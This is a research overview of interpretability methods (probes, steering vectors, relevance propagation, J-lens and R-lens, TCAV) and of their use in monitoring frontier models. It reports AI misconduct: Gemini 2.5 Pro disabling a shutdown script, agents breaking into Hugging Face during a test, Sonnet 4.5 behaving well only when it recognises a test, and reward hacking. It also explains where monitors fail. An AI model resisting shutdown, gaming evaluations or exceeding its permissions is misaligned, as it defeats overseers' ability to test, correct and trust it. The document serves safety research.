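The AISI result measures how much reasoning a model could do out of sight, not how much harmful reasoning it does, since solving a maths problem silently is not misbehaviour. AISI still considers monitoring useful, although it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

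Developers have responded by adding monitors that read activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic in which activation probes form the first layer, "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff. A probe suits the first layer because it adds little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway and the probe only has to classify them.

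Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the behaviour and that the probes can detect it in real time. Such a probe doesn't need a circuit or a full explanation, but it does need examples of the behaviour to learn from, so it is better suited to known kinds of misbehaviour than to new ones.

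Other tools depend less on a list of known problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons as detectors, which requires no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

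### Finding the cause after an incident

Sometimes a model's written reasoning is enough to explain its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a test in which DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems on a computer and told it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like an AI resisting human control. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not examine its activations, which would have taken considerable resources.

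The investigation succeeded because the chain of thought suggested a cause and the researchers could rerun the model to test it. Investigators of a real incident may have neither advantage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

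Henry sees this as a reason to read models' internals. The incident is also evidence for the older method, chain-of-thought monitoring, because OpenAI said its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Better interpretability would not have fixed the company's failure to run that monitor, though it might have helped establish afterwards why the agents acted as they did.

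A transcript from a frontier model provides much of what EASA's recording objective would preserve on an aircraft, but anyone examining the computation also needs the version of the model that was running and permission to use it.

Anthropic has had incidents of its own. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These labels describe a pattern in behaviour, and Lindsey's team hopes to find out what in the model or its training produced it.

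### Models that recognise tests

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to DeepMind's account of the case, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. This is called evaluation awareness, and it undermines even a carefully scored test.

Lindsey's team investigated using a steering vector, a direction in a model's activation space that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. They can obtain one by giving the model two contrasting prompts, for instance one that looks like a test and one that does not, and taking the difference between the resulting activations. When the team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, and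 the much more elaborate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness. Altering activations can also have side effects, and DeepMind calls the difficulty of ruling these out a central problem for such work. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the 0% figure, but it does not establish how often the model would misbehave with real users.

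Later models sometimes suspect a test without mentioning it, which makes the problem harder to see. Anthropic looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using natural language autoencoders, a method introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which encourages the first model to put useful information into the description. Some descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 took a situation to be an evaluation without saying so.

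Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. A fluent description of an activation can be plausible but wrong, like any other explanation, so the independent checks are essential.

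More realistic tests would be an alternative to steering. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often recognise tests. The news site itself advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because a model can recognise a test from inconsistencies. DeepMind doubts that developers can keep making test data realistic enough as models improve.

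### Predicting what training will do

Developers would prefer to prevent misbehaviour rather than detect it. To prevent it, they need to know how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour in situations the training did not include. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a developer might train a model to admit mistakes in conversation and later find that it still conceals them when writing software.

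Interpretability can already help show what training has done. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

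These are diagnoses of finished models. A prediction would have to be made before the training run, or at least before the behaviour appeared, and then prove correct. This standard is demanding but clear, and it resembles Kästner and Crook's idea that a good explanation lets an expert predict what a system will do in a new situation.

### The certifier's questions

A certifier of the runway network from the previous section would begin with the network's intended use and operational design domain (ODD). A frontier model has no intended use narrow enough to test in full. Its developer could write an ODD, but it would become incomplete as soon as users found a new application. Each new application would also require revisiting all nine of EASA's explanation objectives, so certification would never finish.

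The monitor that EASA wants would also have little to measure, because a request in ordinary language can't be placed on a scale like visibility or approach angle. A request that looks harmless may start a task that leads an agent into a situation nobody foresaw.

Next, the certifier would compare the network's outputs with the right answers. An engineer can measure where the runway was, but much of a frontier model's advice can't be checked this way.

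Evaluation awareness is a separate problem because it can make test results a poor guide to behavior in service. EASA's learning assurance relies on performance on unseen test data to indicate performance in service. This is reasonable for the runway network if the test images represent the ODD well, because the network should process an image the same way in a test as in flight. Sonnet 4.5 treated tests differently, so more test cases of the same kind would have produced more zeros.

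Interpretability can help with this last problem, as it did in the steering experiment. It can also provide some evidence where right answers are missing, for example by showing that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. But reading activations won't produce a list of everything people will use a model for. To get the protection of an ODD, developers have to restrict what the model may do or which tasks it may receive.

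### General-purpose models inside regulated products

Companies restrict a general-purpose model when they build a product for one purpose on top of it. The product can then have an intended use even though the underlying model does not. Regulators have mostly applied rules written for narrower software to these products, or postponed deciding how to regulate them.

EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, cover systems that learn from data through supervised and unsupervised learning. Aviación al Día reports that EASA expects to extend the framework later to generative models, reinforcement learning and hybrid approaches. Until then, a company that wants to put a language model in a cockpit has a framework for the surrounding system but not for the model.

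American medical device regulation limits what must be assessed mainly through a device's intended use. A company could build a device on a language model, declare that it only sorts patients' messages by urgency, and test it against doctors' judgements. Those judgements provide right answers to test against, but the declared use only partly restores the operational design domain (ODD), since patients can still write anything and the underlying model keeps abilities that the tests never covered. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices would not require the company to explain individual outputs.

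The exemption for software that advises clinicians depends on reasons that a clinician can review. This was a sensible rule for programs whose reasons were hard to fake, but language models are very good at writing reasons, whatever computation produced the advice. A language model could therefore qualify for the exemption just by giving plausible reasons.

Driving systems show the same mismatch. The car industry's standards call for an account of cause and effect. In Priyadershi and colleagues' pilot, the reasons a model wrote out for its actions often stayed the same when the planned path changed, so a manufacturer could not safely offer them as evidence of what caused the path.

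### Whether interpretability can bear the load

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that trying to reverse-engineer AI models was a mistake from the start. They compare the models to weather systems and brains, which have so many weakly connected parts that scientists study them at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they study the weather without following individual molecules.

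Their more specific argument is about size. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do it too. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule applies, which are often the cases in which a system becomes dangerous.

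They also cite interpretability's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. The researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for the behavior, but the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found that it responded to another kind when they tried a different dataset. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

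Potts (2025) disputes this pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect every part. This is encouraging, but access to every weight has not so far made the weights easy to summarise.

A better reply is that the argument about size applies only to explanations of a whole model. The question of whether a model is treating a conversation as a test can have a short answer even if the model has no short description. Similarly, meteorologists can measure air pressure without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, since they recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. The steering vector that exposed Sonnet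 4.5's behaviour is a tool of this kind. Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique is a strong objection to relying on circuits and SAEs for complete understanding, but a much weaker objection to using probes and steering.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it explicitly plans to lie. The detector would do very well on a test full of such plans but fail on more strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review, broadly supports DeepMind's approach but criticizes it for giving researchers no way to notice when a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal.

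Partial insight is therefore more useful for finding a fault than for ruling one out. Subtracting the vector from Sonnet 4.5 raised the rate of misbehaviour, which was informative even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. If the rate had stayed at 0%, they could not have concluded that the model was safe, because the vector might not have captured how the model recognised tests. Similarly, a monitor that catches some reward hacking is useful, but approving a model because the monitor flagged nothing requires some idea of what the monitor misses.

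Potts conceded in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without, as far as the public knows, identifying any circuit. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. By December, DeepMind was citing Sonnet 4.5 as a case in which such tests had begun to fail.

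## Relevance propagation, from image classifiers to large language models

In 2015 Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which became one of the most widely used ways to make heatmaps for image classifiers. By October 2026, Anthropic researchers were using some of its rules in a tool for reading language models' activations. Over that period, researchers kept the basic operation, a calculation that runs backwards through the network, but changed how it treats particular parts of the network and, to a greater extent, what they want from it.

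### How LRP divides up a score

A network normally computes forwards, from input to output. LRP starts from an output score, such as the score for "cancer", and works back one layer at a time. Each unit receives part of the score, called its relevance, and passes it on to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the share that goes to input i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

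where xᵢ is the value of the input, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j, and the sum covers all of the unit's inputs. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 2 and 1. The first input contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 1 × 1 = 1, so the output is 5. If the unit's relevance is also 5, the inputs receive 4 and 1. An input that feeds several units adds up its shares from all of them. In practice, programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

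Because each unit passes on exactly what it received, the total stays the same in every layer. This conservation property means that the pixels' scores add up to the network's output, so an engineer can read each score as that pixel's share of the decision. But conservation does not make the shares correct, since giving all 5 points to the first input would also preserve the total.

A unit may also add a constant, called a bias, regardless of its inputs. If the unit above had a bias of 5, its output would be 10 and the two inputs would account for only half of it. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, note that Bach and colleagues counted the bias as an extra input. The total is then correct, but part of it is not assigned to any pixel.

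For a simple unit like this one, LRP gives the same answer as an older method, gradient times input. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in an input. Here the gradients are the weights, 2 and 1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives 4 and 1 again. The two methods give different answers where a network does more than add up weighted inputs, as language models do in every layer.

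### AttnLRP and the problem of multiplication

Large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them accordingly. Unlike the fixed weights in the example, attention weights depend on the text, so the model multiplies two quantities it has just computed. The original rule does not specify how to divide relevance between them. It also does not handle softmax well, the function that turns raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1. According to Achtibat and colleagues, earlier attempts to apply LRP to transformers were numerically unstable or not very faithful.

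AttnLRP takes a prompt and the score of one output token, then assigns relevance to every input token and every neuron in the model in a single backward pass. At a multiplication, it gives half of the relevance to each side. At a softmax, it replaces the curved function with a straight-line approximation around the current values and divides the relevance according to the slopes. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers and found it more faithful than the alternatives. They also used the relevance scores to find neurons to alter, which is closer to mechanistic interpretability than producing a heatmap is. By disabling one neuron and activating others, they changed a model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

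*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the principle, set out by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, that an attribution method must give the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. The proof needs only the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, then splits that second 12 equally, so the inputs 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. A developer who reorders a multiplication to make it run faster could therefore change the explanation without changing any output.

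In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the multiplications prevents this exact rearrangement. You et al. therefore experimented on small networks without softmax, which classified images of handwritten digits, and the two arrangements again produced different scores.

They also compared AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes each input in turn and measures how far the output falls. On BERT, a small language model, an older variant called CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the information they select. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on tests that insert or delete words in order of relevance.

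Leave-one-out is not a perfect standard either. In the example, removing any input reduces the output to zero, so all three inputs score 24 and the scores add up to 72, three times the output. Leave-one-out therefore lacks the conservation that LRP preserves. The dependence on the order of multiplication is a more serious objection because it applies whichever standard is used.

### Relevance patching

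Activation patching tests a component directly by replacing its activations, but it is slow, because each component needs a separate run. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient

The shortcut assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes, which is often badly wrong in deep networks.

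*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) kept this formula but replaced the gradient with the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Two of its four authors are at the Technical University of Berlin, like some of AttnLRP's, and a third is Neel Nanda, so the work joined the two research communities as well as their methods. RelP, short for relevance patching, takes a pair of contrasting prompts and a measure of the output, and estimates how much each component matters to the difference. Three of its rules for the backward pass reappear in later methods.

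Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to keep them at a manageable size. One common method divides each activation by the root mean square of all of them. For activations of 1 and 7, the root mean square is 5, so the 7 becomes 1.4. Doubling both activations would also double the divisor and leave the result at 1.4. Gradient times input therefore assigns −0.028 to the 1 and 0.028 to the 7, which add up to zero, so the 1.4 of relevance is lost. The normalisation rule prevents this by treating the divisor as a constant 5, which gives the 7 the full 1.4.

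The **identity rule** applies to the nonlinear function that usually follows a layer's weighted sum. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. Gradient times input gives 2.18, more than the output, because the gradient also includes how the factor changes with the input. The identity rule holds the factor at 0.88 and gives 1.76.

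Many models have gates, where one computed number multiplies another to control how much of it gets through. Suppose a gate computes 2 × 3 = 6. The output's slope with respect to the 2 is 3, so gradient times input assigns the 2 a relevance of 2 × 3 = 6. The slope with respect to the 3 is 2, so the 3 also gets 6. The total is 12, twice the real output. The half rule assigns 3 to each, so the total equals the output.

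RelP also treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. None of these rules changes the model's forward pass. In code, they treat part of the calculation as fixed during the backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The second prompt of each pair swapped the names. They ran full activation patching and checked how well attribution patching and RelP each approximated its results. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP but 0.006 for attribution patching, which made the latter's estimates worthless. RelP did better across eight models, though the largest had only 7 billion weights and the main comparison used one simple task. This is still stronger evidence than most heatmaps have, because the estimates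 were checked against actual interventions on the network rather than a person's opinion of what looked right.

### The Jacobian lens

The next method came from Anthropic and did not originally use LRP. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to the residual stream in the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works in the late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones, possibly because the middle layers store concepts in a different form.

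Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a correction in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a table of slopes called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one number at a middle layer on one number at the final layer, either at the same token or a later one. The team computed these tables with ordinary gradients and averaged them over token positions and 1,000 prompts. For a middle layer ℓ,

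Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

where h is the residual stream and t and t′ are positions in the text. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by Jℓ and then applies the model's usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jℓh))

W is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, and norm is the usual rescaling. This is the logit lens when Jℓ leaves the activation unchanged. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

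The averaging matters most, because the slopes in a single prompt reflect what the model is doing with a concept in that context. The average keeps only the general tendency, so the list contains words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, even if it doesn't say them in the current context. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In alignment tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional". When the team removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before, which is consistent with the steering experiment on the same model.

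In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the same slopes to find directions for kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity or conflicting evidence. Pushing a model's activations along these directions made the model hesitate even over simple questions. The directions therefore have some influence on behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model uses every word the lens lists.

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and near the end they show only what the model is about to write. Barez and colleagues put the useful range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. The benefit also varies between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the J-lens detected a relevant concept many layers before the logit lens did in two Qwen models, but in Gemma both lenses detected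 it only near the output. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a lens that works well on one model will work as well on another.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent replication on two small versions of GPT-2, the logit lens was better than the J-lens at recovering the token that the model ranked first. It did better in all 11 layers of the smaller model and in 22 of 23 layers of the larger one, on 60 prompts not used in fitting. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which should have been its strength.

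The lens was fitted on only 30 text sequences, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. This is an obvious weakness, but probably not the main explanation. Refitting with 150 sequences made little difference, and researchers working on larger models have got useful readings from lenses fitted on 25 prompts.

The choice of model seems more important. GPT-2 is unusually well suited to the logit lens, and the larger version tested had only 355 million weights. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found that as models grow, the logit lens agrees less with lenses trained for each model. The main test also favoured the logit lens, because it measured how well each lens recovered the next token, not whether it found an intermediate concept that the model never writes. None of this explains the poor result on later tokens. The replication is therefore good evidence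 that the J-lens can fail on a small model, but weak evidence about frontier models.

### The R-lens

The noise in the early layers may arise because those layers contain nothing that corresponds to words, or because the lens fails to read what is there. Gradients travel back from the final layer, so errors have more steps to build up before they reach the early layers. The same problem had ruined attribution patching in GPT-2 Large, and in August 2026 the R-lens applied RelP's solution to it.

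The R-lens takes the same activations as the J-lens and returns the same kind of word list, differing only in that its slopes come from a backward pass with the normalisation, identity and half rules. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) states formally that this changes which directions stand out but introduces no new activations or output vocabulary. Attention keeps its ordinary gradients, so You and colleagues' criticism of AttnLRP's attention rule does not apply directly. However, the half rule makes the same equal split as their counterexample, so the R-lens could still depend somewhat on how a programmer writes the network.

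The developers released matched pairs of J-lenses and R-lenses for eight open models. The accompanying page, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, lists five dense models with 4 to 27 billion weights, of which four are Qwen models and one is Gemma 3. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Two are Qwen models, with 35 and 122 billion weights, and the third is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion.

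The main test covered five kinds of text in which the model should represent a concept that the text does not state. For example, a model completing "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" should represent Mars. Other texts contained a misspelled word, a foreign-language question, the first line of a rhyming couplet or a passage that evokes an idea such as fame. The score was how often the concept appeared among a lens's top ten words, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It beat the J-lens on all the others, and the gap grew with model size and was largest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

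The R-lens can find a concept at an earlier layer than the J-lens. In the sentence "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not find it until layer 14. The J-lens usually does find the concept at a later layer, so the R-lens is more useful for following a computation through the layers than for checking whether a concept appears at all. One exception is the word "Verona", where the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

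An early reading of "Japan" might be an association with sushi that the model never uses. To check, the developers took 30 such two-step questions and removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's activations. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. This is the best evidence for the R-lens, because removing a direction that was only associated with the right word should not affect the answer.

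The trend with size is less certain. For DeepSeek, the developers tried several versions of the backward rules and kept the one with the best readings, which multiplied the gradient through one part of the network by four. The J-lens received no comparable tuning, so some of the largest advantage may come from tuning. The models also differed in architecture, and eight models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

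### The J++ lens

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a further version, the J++ lens. They observed that some token positions produce very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that counts all positions equally. Their solution is to group similar activations at each layer, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and combine the results:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes eight groups, whose weights can be negative. Researchers choose the weights by trying the lens on questions with a known intermediate step. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart". They count only questions the model answers correctly. In practice, the weighting mostly serves to discard groups that give poor readings.

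The backward pass uses LRP, as in the R-lens, and a final filter removes irrelevant tokens from the output. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a researcher can use it in place of a J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

This selection carries the same risk as discarding heatmaps that miss the tumour. A group of activations with unreadable output may be doing something important that no single word describes. Discarding it makes the lens's output easier to read but doesn't show that the discarded part was noise. The questions used to fit the lens reduce this risk somewhat, since a model that correctly counts the heart's chambers has probably identified the heart. They help less with strategic deception, because researchers have few examples of it with a known intermediate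 step.

| Method | Input | Backward pass | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | One image or other input, one output score | Shares relevance by contribution | A score for each part of the input |
| AttnLRP | A prompt, one output token's score | Adds rules for multiplication and softmax | A score for each token and neuron |
| RelP | Two contrasting prompts, a measure of the output | Normalisation, identity and half rules; fixed attention weights | The estimated effect of each component |
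| J-lens | An activation | Ordinary gradients, averaged over many texts | A ranked list of words |
| R-lens | An activation | The J-lens average with RelP's three rules | A ranked list of words |
| J++ lens | An activation | LRP rules, with a weighted average of eight groups | A filtered list of words |

### Why input heatmaps and SHAP have mattered less at the frontier

Only LRP and AttnLRP score the input. Researchers who extended the method towards frontier models kept its backward rules but largely dropped the heatmap, partly because of the kind of question they ask. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. A heatmap addresses only the second. It might highlight an implausible company name in a prompt, but it would not show whether the model had concluded from the name that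 it was being tested.

SHAP has the same limit and is also expensive. It estimates Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The formula gives the average change in output when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

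If absent inputs are set to zero, the gate 2 × 3 = 6 outputs zero until both numbers are present. Each number is added last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 3, the same as under the half rule. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, each input's value is 8, whichever multiplication the network does first. Shapley values therefore avoid the flaw that You and colleagues found in AttnLRP, and they still add up to the output.

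Calculating SHAP values exactly requires considering every combination of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. A loan application with 20 facts has about a million. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹, so SHAP has to use a sample or another approximation. Absent inputs are also harder to define in language. A lender can replace a missing income with an average one, but a sentence with half its words removed is unlike anything the model would normally process, so the model's response to it may do little to explain its response to the original sentence.

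The computation required can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP needs only one backward pass for each output token. Long outputs create another difficulty, the number of scores, which faster computation doesn't reduce. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens of instructions and files, then writes 10,000 tokens and deletes a database along the way, the heatmaps for all its output tokens would contain 500 million scores in total, not counting scores for the influence of the agent's own earlier words.

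An investigator could explain only the token that begins the delete command. But the plan to delete may appear thousands of tokens earlier, and the heatmap would then mostly highlight that plan. Tracing the plan back to the original instructions means repeating the explanation for each important token in the plan. Gradients can't pass through the random choice of each token or through an outside tool the agent called. Leave-one-out avoids gradients, but removing one sentence from the instructions may lead the agent to take completely different steps. The investigator would need many runs to separate the sentence's effect from chance.

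Dividing the context into larger parts makes this more manageable. With ten parts, such as the system instructions, the user's request and each file, there are only 1,024 combinations to test. Even that may be too many when each run takes hours. It often takes fewer runs to start with a hypothesis about which part of the input matters and change only that part, as DeepMind's researchers did when they clarified the shutdown instruction and saw Gemini comply.

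Input attribution is still used for narrower questions about language models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score individual tokens as part of a method for reducing false statements by models that handle both images and text. The output to be explained in this setting can be a single word, and a heatmap can help show whether that word came from the picture.

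## Concepts found inside a model and concepts built into it

The J-lens lists the words an activation tends to produce, so an investigator doesn't have to choose a concept first. Engineers working on narrow models have more often started with a concept they cared about, such as a sign of disease, and tested whether the network used it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gave them a standard method for this, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

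### Testing a concept with examples

Suppose a network grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can threaten sight. A doctor wants to know whether microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, influence a grade. She collects some images that show them (30 pictures of a concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests) and some random images. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept images' activations.

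The last step measures how the output responds when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, h is the rest of the network's calculation of the score for one grade, ∇h is its gradient, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one image is (2, 1), then S = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. If the gradient for another image is (1, −2), then S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and more of the concept would lower it. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive:

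TCAV = (images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images in the class)

If S is positive for 80 of 100 images, the score is 0.8. The score does not depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image would score 1.

Any set of pictures produces some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. The check removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for recognising zebras.

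Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also scored fairly high. This fits the network's frequent mistaking of grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give that sign less importance. TCAV had suggested a cause in terms she could use, but Kim and colleagues did not report changing the network to see whether the errors stopped, so the explanation remained a plausible hypothesis.

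### One direction, several uses

The linear classifier in TCAV is a probe, and researchers use the same kind of probe on language models. For an activation x, it computes

probability of the concept = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w plays the part of the concept vector. Researchers can also steer a model with such a vector, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5. TCAV's sensitivity S is the effect that an extremely small amount of steering would have on the output.

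A direction that detects a concept may still be useless for controlling it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million weights, the confidence of the model's output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could raise a flag before the model produced its first word.

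### Probes in deployed frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to detect misuse of their deployed models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the final decision combines the two scores:

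final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an example based on Google's open model Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

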